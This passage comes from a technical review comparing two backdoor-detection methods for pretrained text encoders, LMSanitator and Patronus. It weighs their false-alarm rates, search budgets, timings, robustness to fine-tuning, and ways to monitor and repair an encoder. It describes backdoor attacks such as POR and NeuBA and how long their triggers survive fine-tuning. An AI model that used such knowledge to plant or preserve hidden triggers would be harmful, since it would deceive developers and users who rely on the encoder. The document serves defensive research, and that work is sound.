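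A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to repeat this step. Poisoning RoBERTa-large took less than 70 minutes on one graphics card, so poisoning five such models would take under six hours. Choosing which attack to imitate is harder, because the real attacker may have used another. Wei and colleagues mention only backdoored models at this stage. A defender can use those to find which thresholds real backdoors pass, but also needs clean models to find which thresholds harmless candidates fail.

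Patronus needs calibration too. Zhao and colleagues chose its two cut-offs by plotting the cosines of known triggers and normal words, and report that the cut-offs separated the two groups with 98.7% accuracy. They appear to have measured this on the same words, which would make the figure optimistic. The 95.3% on GPT-Neo is a better guide, because they had already fixed the cut-offs when they tested that model. (Their abstract gives 98.7% as the recall for backdoor detection, but in the experiment it is the accuracy for individual words.)

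Accuracy on words also doesn't translate directly into accuracy on encoders, because Patronus tests eight candidates per round. If 1.3% of harmless words passed, about 10% of clean encoders would have at least one passing candidate after one round, and about 41% after five. The true rate could be far lower, because the 1.3% of errors may be mostly triggers that failed the test. It could also be higher, because a search selects the words with the strongest effects, while normal words picked at random mostly have weak effects.

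The encoder-level results can't settle whether a candidate is a backdoor. Patronus detected 435 of 436 backdoored encoders, but the test included no clean ones, so it doesn't show how often Patronus would flag a clean encoder. In a clean BERT, the triggers that Zhao and colleagues inserted met neither cut-off. But a search would look for the words with the strongest effects on that encoder, so its candidates could come much closer to meeting them.

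Patronus also found extra words in RoBERTa and DeBERTa that act like triggers although nobody planted them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these words are a side effect of planting several triggers at once, much like LMSanitator's combined vectors. But without clean encoders for comparison, we can't rule out that they are natural triggers that were there before the attack. Running the same search on clean copies of the two models would help show which explanation is right.

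### What a fairer test would include

A test of a scan should include enough clean encoders to measure a low false-alarm rate. If 1 in 100 encoders has a backdoor and the scan finds 92% of them, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.9% or less for a flag to be right at least half the time. The scan would have to run on about 300 clean encoders without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below even 1%.

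Those encoders should come from many sources. The 480 clean models in LMSanitator's test all descend from four public encoders. They may share the same natural triggers, so they provide less evidence than 480 unrelated models would. A better collection would include untouched pretrained encoders, specialist models and text-embedding models with known sticky tokens. It should also include encoders that received the same extra training as the backdoored ones, but without triggers. Otherwise the scan might be responding to the extra training instead of the backdoor.

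Testers should fix the thresholds in advance and include attacks that weren't used to choose them. UOR would be a good test attack because it learns its target vectors. The scan should also cover all the outputs that an attacker might target. Publishing recall and false alarms at several thresholds would let defenders choose their own trade-off.

### Confirming a candidate

Until such tests exist, a defender can treat a flag as a reason for further checks. If those checks removed nine in ten of LMSanitator's false alarms without dismissing any real backdoors, the probability that a flagged encoder has a backdoor would rise from 13% to about 60%.

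The check that takes the least compute is to freeze the candidate and insert it into several hundred new sentences, preferably from a different source. A soft prompt has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it may fit peculiarities of the probe sentences. A planted trigger should keep its shift and concentration on new text. The defender should compare the results with those for seven random rows of the embedding table inserted the same way, which show how much any insertion of that length changes the output. This check doesn't rule out natural triggers, because they also work on new text.

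The defender can also test a candidate by repeating the search from unrelated starting tokens. A target vector should recur more often than a chance result. In the comparison with PICCOLO, for example, LMSanitator converged 15 times on BERT-large and found four planted vectors, so it must have reached some of them more than once or stopped at vectors nobody planted. The defender should turn off the path loss, which discourages repeats, and subtract the average clean output before comparing the recovered vectors. Without the subtraction, candidates that merely move sentences to the average would seem to agree.

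Requiring a second hit makes real backdoors easier to miss. With a single planted vector in RoBERTa-large, 30 independent runs have a 79% chance of finding it at least once, but only a 45% chance of finding it at least twice. The defender would need about 58 runs for a 79% chance of finding it at least twice.

The recovered vector itself may also reveal the attack. A vector made of equal-length blocks of numbers close to +1 or −1, as in POR, is very unlikely to have arisen by chance, but an encoder may still have a backdoor if the recovered vector lacks this pattern.

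If the search returned real words, the defender can also test them on a related public encoder. The image experiments by Tao and colleagues suggest that natural triggers often work across models trained on the same data. A word that affects only the suspect encoder is therefore more likely to be a planted trigger than one that has the same effect in both. This test requires a related encoder without the same backdoor, which is hard to guarantee if both encoders come from the same publisher.

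## Comparing the two searches on recall, cost and fine-tuning

Finding a planted vector can take dozens of search runs, and confirming it takes more. The computation needed depends on the encoder, the search, and whether the defender needs a single hit or every trigger. The choice of search also depends on whether the developer will fine-tune the encoder, because retraining its weights for a task changes the output vectors that LMSanitator recovers but not the words that Patronus recovers.

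### How many runs to budget

Suppose one run finds a particular target vector with probability p. If the runs are independent, the number needed to find it with probability c is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For RoBERTa-large with a single planted vector, each run's chance of success, p, is about 1/20, so a standard scan of 30 runs has a 79% chance of success. A 95% chance takes 59 runs, and a 99% chance takes 90. Wei and colleagues' 30 runs took just under 16 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card, or 32 seconds each, so 59 runs would take about half an hour. Runs on BERT-base took 14 seconds each. The table applies these speeds to easier and harder vectors.

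| Chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance | Time, RoBERTa-large | Time, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 26 hours | 12 hours |

These are minimum budgets, because the formula assumes that all encoders are equally hard to search. If an encoder has two planted vectors and a run has a 1/20 chance of finding each, about one run in ten should succeed, and 30 runs per encoder should detect 96% of encoders. LMSanitator detected 83% of RoBERTa-large encoders with two word triggers and 93% of those with two phrase triggers. Some encoders are evidently harder to search than average, and extra runs help less on those.

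A scan can stop at its first convincing candidate, so scanning a backdoored encoder usually takes less than the full budget. If 1 in 20 runs succeeds, the scan takes 20 runs on average, or about 11 minutes on RoBERTa-large. Scanning a clean encoder takes the full budget unless there is a false alarm.

Finding every vector takes longer. If an encoder has six vectors and each run has a 1/20 chance of reaching each one, 93 runs find all six 95% of the time. Wei and colleagues' long searches used 1,000 runs per encoder and still missed 13 of 252 vectors, so for a few vectors the chance per run must be much lower than 1/20.

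### What makes an LMSanitator run slow

Wei and colleagues timed both budgets on twelve encoders, including these seven.

| Encoder | Layers | File size | 30 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 414 MB | 7 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 476 MB | 6 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| XLNet-base | 12 | 446 MB | 17 minutes | 9.3 hours |
| ALBERT-large | 24 | 68 MB | 16 minutes | 9.3 hours |
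| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 1.4 GB | 16 minutes | 11.2 hours |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1.3 GB | 16 minutes | 13.7 hours |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 1.4 GB | 44 minutes | 24.4 hours |

They attribute the gap between base and large models to depth, since each update passes forwards and backwards through 24 layers instead of 12. ALBERT-large supports this, because it took the same time as BERT-large for 30 runs even though it reuses one set of weights in all its layers and its file is about a twentieth the size. Large models also have wider layers, with 1,024 numbers per token instead of 768, which probably explains why they take more than twice as long.

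The search probably takes longer on XLNet because more of its runs converge, and only runs that converge complete all four passes over the probe text. In the comparison with PICCOLO, all 20 runs on each XLNet encoder converged, which would account for most of the difference in time from the other encoders.

These times for a quick verdict are similar to those of the label-based methods. PICCOLO took nearly six minutes on a BERT-base classifier, and DBS took three to ten minutes per classifier on a different GPU.

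### Patronus's time per encoder

Zhao and colleagues report that five rounds of beam search on 30 encoders with single-token triggers planted by POR-1 took 31.1 hours, or 62 minutes per encoder. Five rounds of greedy search took 4.4 hours, or 9 minutes per encoder.

The NeuBA totals are much lower, at 12.2 hours for beam search and 1.9 for greedy search, but they probably cover fewer encoders. The published recall percentages fit a total of 84 planted triggers, or 14 encoders with six triggers each. If so, beam search would have taken about 52 minutes per encoder, close to the POR-1 figure.

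The hardware behind Patronus's search times is uncertain. The first version of the paper lists eight V100 graphics cards, while the revised version lists eight H800s, which are much faster, yet reports the same hours. It is also unclear whether all eight cards worked on one encoder at a time, in which case an hour of searching used eight hours of card time. Another test, on BERT and XLNet encoders, gives 0.178 hours for five rounds of beam search, which is 11 minutes if it refers to a single encoder. The times are useful for comparing Patronus's settings with one another, but a direct comparison with LMSanitator's times could be off by a large factor.

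Patronus's search time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and faster than in proportion to the number of triggers sought. Without random trigger sampling, searching for eight triggers took nine times as long as searching for two, because each update tests more replacements and each test covers more text. For POR-1, beam search was seven times slower than greedy search because it measures the loss more often.

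The time an LMSanitator run takes does not increase with the number of triggers in the encoder or the size of any dictionary. The total time depends mainly on how many runs the defender needs.

### The published comparison

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same encoders. The table gives their POR-1 results, with the hours converted to minutes per encoder. Recall is the share of planted triggers found.

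| Search | Recall, tokens | Minutes, tokens | Recall, words | Minutes, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patronus, greedy, 5 rounds | 89% | 9 | 59% | 9 |
| Patronus, beam, 2 rounds | 91% | 28 | 58% | 29 |
| Patronus, beam, 5 rounds | 100% | 62 | 77% | 63 |
| LMSanitator as rebuilt, 25 runs | 70% | 25 | 42% | 19 |
| LMSanitator as rebuilt, 50 runs | 82% | 69 | 51% | 64 |
| LMSanitator as rebuilt, 100 runs | 92% | 207 | 61% | 120 |

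Patronus is clearly better on these figures. Two rounds of beam search recover nearly as many tokens as 100 runs of LMSanitator in about a seventh of the time, and the greedy search comes close in nine minutes.

Zhao and colleagues rebuilt LMSanitator for this comparison, replacing the soft prompt in Wei and colleagues' published method with a token search. This let them count recovered triggers the same way for both methods, but it required LMSanitator to find real words, which the original was designed to avoid.

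The timings also suggest that the two versions behave differently. Wei and colleagues' 1,000-run searches averaged 9.3 hours across their twelve encoders, so 100 runs would take about 56 minutes on a single RTX 3090. The rebuilt version took 207 minutes for tokens on more powerful hardware. Doubling the number of runs roughly tripled its time on tokens, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain why.

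The comparison still suggests that searching for eight triggers at once with a contrastive loss works better than adapting LMSanitator to return tokens. It provides little evidence about whether Patronus finds more backdoors than the original LMSanitator. The original's recall of 94.8% doesn't show which finds more either, because it is the recall of target vectors, measured on different encoders with ten times as many runs.

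A fair test would run the original method and Patronus on the same encoders and GPU. Testers could convert the words Patronus finds into vectors by inserting them into the probe text and reading the encoder's outputs, then count how many planted vectors each method recovered per hour. No such test seems to have been published.

The revised Patronus paper adds a small test on clean encoders. Patronus flagged none of 15, whereas LMSanitator flagged 6% of 480 in Wei and colleagues' test. However, no false alarms in 15 encoders is consistent with a true rate as high as 18%, so the difference is weak evidence that Patronus raises fewer false alarms. On backdoored encoders, only 53% of the triggers Patronus flagged were ones the attacker had planted (41% for tokens and 83% for words).

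### Monitoring a frozen encoder

A developer who has found a backdoor may still want to use the encoder. With prompt-tuning, which leaves the weights frozen, LMSanitator's sign-matching monitor can detect triggered text. The monitor uses an output that the classifier already computes, so clean text needs no second pass through the encoder.

Wei and colleagues timed 1,000 classifications, one text at a time, with and without the monitor.

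| Encoder | No monitor | Checking the classifier's own output | Running a separate encoder first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8.4 s | 9.3 s | 16.8 s |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 s | 13.3 s | 23.4 s |
| BERT-large | 16.1 s | 17.3 s | 31.1 s |
| RoBERTa-large | 19.2 s | 23.1 s | 42.3 s |

Wei and colleagues put the added time at 11%, which matches the result for BERT-base, but the figure ranges from 7% on BERT-large to 20% on RoBERTa-large. Triggered text takes longer because the monitor must also locate the trigger by deleting words. In a 30-word text, a one-word trigger requires up to 30 extra passes and a two-word trigger up to 59. These extra passes matter little unless an attacker sends many triggered texts to slow the service.

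The monitor also did better than ONION, a defence that deletes words when doing so makes the text more predictable. Across four combinations of task, attack and encoder, LMSanitator reduced classification accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for ONION. The attack also succeeded less often with LMSanitator than with ONION in all four. For a RoBERTa-base encoder with a BToP backdoor, for example, the success rate fell from 100% to 0.6% with LMSanitator and to 36% with ONION.

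Prompt-tuning can change the outputs even though the weights stay frozen. P-tuning adds trainable vectors only to the input, while P-tuning v2 adds them at every layer and can change the outputs more. The monitor cut the attack's success rate to below 5% in 23 of 24 tests with P-tuning, but in only 27 of 48 with P-tuning v2. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra trainable parameters.

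But the tests also used different attacks, with BToP in all the P-tuning tests and POR and NeuBA in the P-tuning v2 tests. The monitor succeeded in 20 of the 24 POR tests but only 7 of the 24 NeuBA tests, so most of the gap comes from NeuBA. The POR results show that recovered vectors can remain useful even when training changes the encoder's outputs somewhat.

### Do recovered vectors survive fine-tuning?

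Zhao and colleagues base their case for Patronus on what they call the parameter shift problem. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the same text produces a different output. A vector recovered before fine-tuning may therefore no longer match the output for triggered text, whereas the trigger word stays the same.

This problem affects a developer who keeps a backdoored encoder and wants to recognise its triggers later. It does not affect the initial scan, because both methods can inspect a downloaded encoder before anyone fine-tunes it.

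In the LMSanitator paper, Wei and colleagues report evidence that fine-tuning moves the vectors. They planted a POR backdoor in RoBERTa-base and trained it on 6,000 AG News examples. The triggered outputs stayed close to the target vector with prompt-tuning but ended up far from it with fine-tuning. The attack also became less successful as the fine-tuning set grew. They cite a similar result from the POR paper, that triggers lose much of their effect once the developer fine-tunes on more than 32,000 examples. If triggers always stopped working by the time the vectors became outdated, this would matter little to the developer.

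But triggers can survive much more fine-tuning than that. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored BERT encoders for three passes over each of nine datasets. The table compares the attack's success rate on six of these datasets with the rate on a clean encoder.

| Dataset | Training examples | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam (email) | 2,603 | 41% | 98% | 98% | 4% |
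| IMDB (film reviews) | 22,500 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Enron (email) | 24,944 | 31% | 59% | 35% | 0% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 60,614 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 108,000 | 35% | 78% | 91% | 6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 585,000 | 24% | 80% | 95% | 12% |

POR-2 still worked 95% of the time after about 110,000 training updates on Yelp, but only 35% of the time after far less training on Enron. The amount of data therefore doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives, and 32,000 examples is not a safe threshold. NeuBA was weaker overall and had almost no effect on IMDB.

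Together, the two papers suggest that a trigger can keep working after its output has moved away from the recovered vector. Neither shows how often this would defeat LMSanitator's monitor. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of defences on fine-tuned models does not include LMSanitator. Wei and colleagues' evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that keeps similar outputs together but does not preserve the distances between groups.

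Sign matching can also tolerate a large change. Suppose fine-tuning adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of a vector of +1s and −1s. An entry keeps its sign with probability Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected match rate stays above the monitor's 80% cut-off until

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{0.84}=1.19,\qquad \cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}=0.64$$

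At that point the vector has turned by about 50 degrees, so a recovered vector can change a lot and still be useful. This is only a rough guide, because real changes are unlikely to be independent across entries. Measuring match rates on the fine-tuned encoders would settle the question.

A developer could also avoid the problem by keeping an untouched copy of the encoder and passing each text through it first. Fine-tuning the classifier would not affect the vectors recovered from that copy. The extra pass would roughly double the time per text, as the separate encoder did in Wei and colleagues' timings.

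Updating the vectors would take less computation. LMSanitator saves the soft prompt that produced each vector, so the developer could insert the prompt into the fine-tuned encoder and record the new output. The prompt is an input, like a trigger word, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. But the prompt may stop activating the backdoor even if the trigger still works, and nobody seems to have tested this.

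### Using recovered words to filter and repair

Filtering with a list of trigger words takes very little compute, because the developer only has to search each text for those words. The filter misses every trigger that isn't on the list, while a recovered vector can reveal a trigger whose words the developer never found. If the list includes words that aren't triggers, the filter also blocks harmless text.

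The developer can also use the recovered triggers to repair the encoder. One way is to retrain it on correctly labelled text that contains the triggers. Zhao and colleagues also offer a method that needs no labels. It trains the encoder to produce the same output with and without each trigger, while a second loss term keeps its outputs on clean text close to those of a frozen copy.

With POR-2, the label-free repair reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 9% on SST-2 and from 91% to 3% on AG News, about the same as for a clean encoder. It was less successful on OLID, a collection of offensive and harmless tweets, where the rate remained at 46%, compared with 31% for a clean encoder. (The POR-1 results for this method repeat four datasets' figures under other datasets' names, so they are not reliable.)

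Zhao and colleagues argue that the repair can work without finding every trigger, because the triggers share a region of the output space and removing some disables the rest. This is hard to reconcile with Patronus's own search, which relies on different triggers producing clearly separate outputs. A developer should search the repaired encoder again instead of assuming that the missed triggers no longer work.

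### Which search to run first

Thirty runs of LMSanitator are a good quick check for a base-size encoder, since they take 6 to 17 minutes on one RTX 3090 and don't depend on a dictionary. If the defender doesn't know which output type the attacker targeted, scanning all three takes about three times as long. For RoBERTa-large, Patronus in both token and word modes is a better start, because 30 LMSanitator runs missed more than a fifth of the backdoored models, while Patronus detected every RoBERTa encoder in its test. If Patronus finds nothing, it is still worth running LMSanitator, since the trigger may not be in Patronus's vocabulary or dictionary.

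A defender who wants a full list of triggers should start with five rounds of Patronus's beam search in each mode, which would take about two hours per encoder at the published speeds. A long LMSanitator search can then help find triggers that Patronus missed. The defender inserts each word Patronus found into the probe text and checks which of LMSanitator's vectors the encoder's output matches. A vector without a matching word may belong to a missed trigger, or it may come from a combination of two known triggers.

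For an encoder that will stay frozen, LMSanitator is the better first choice because its monitor needs only the target vectors. Its search takes 3 to 24 hours, depending on the encoder, but the developer runs it only once and can use the results for every task built on that encoder.

A developer who plans to fine-tune the encoder should run Patronus first, because the words it finds can be used for both filtering and repair. LMSanitator is still worth running before fine-tuning, to look for triggers outside Patronus's dictionary. If either search finds convincing evidence of a backdoor and there is a trustworthy alternative, replacing the encoder is safer than repairing it.
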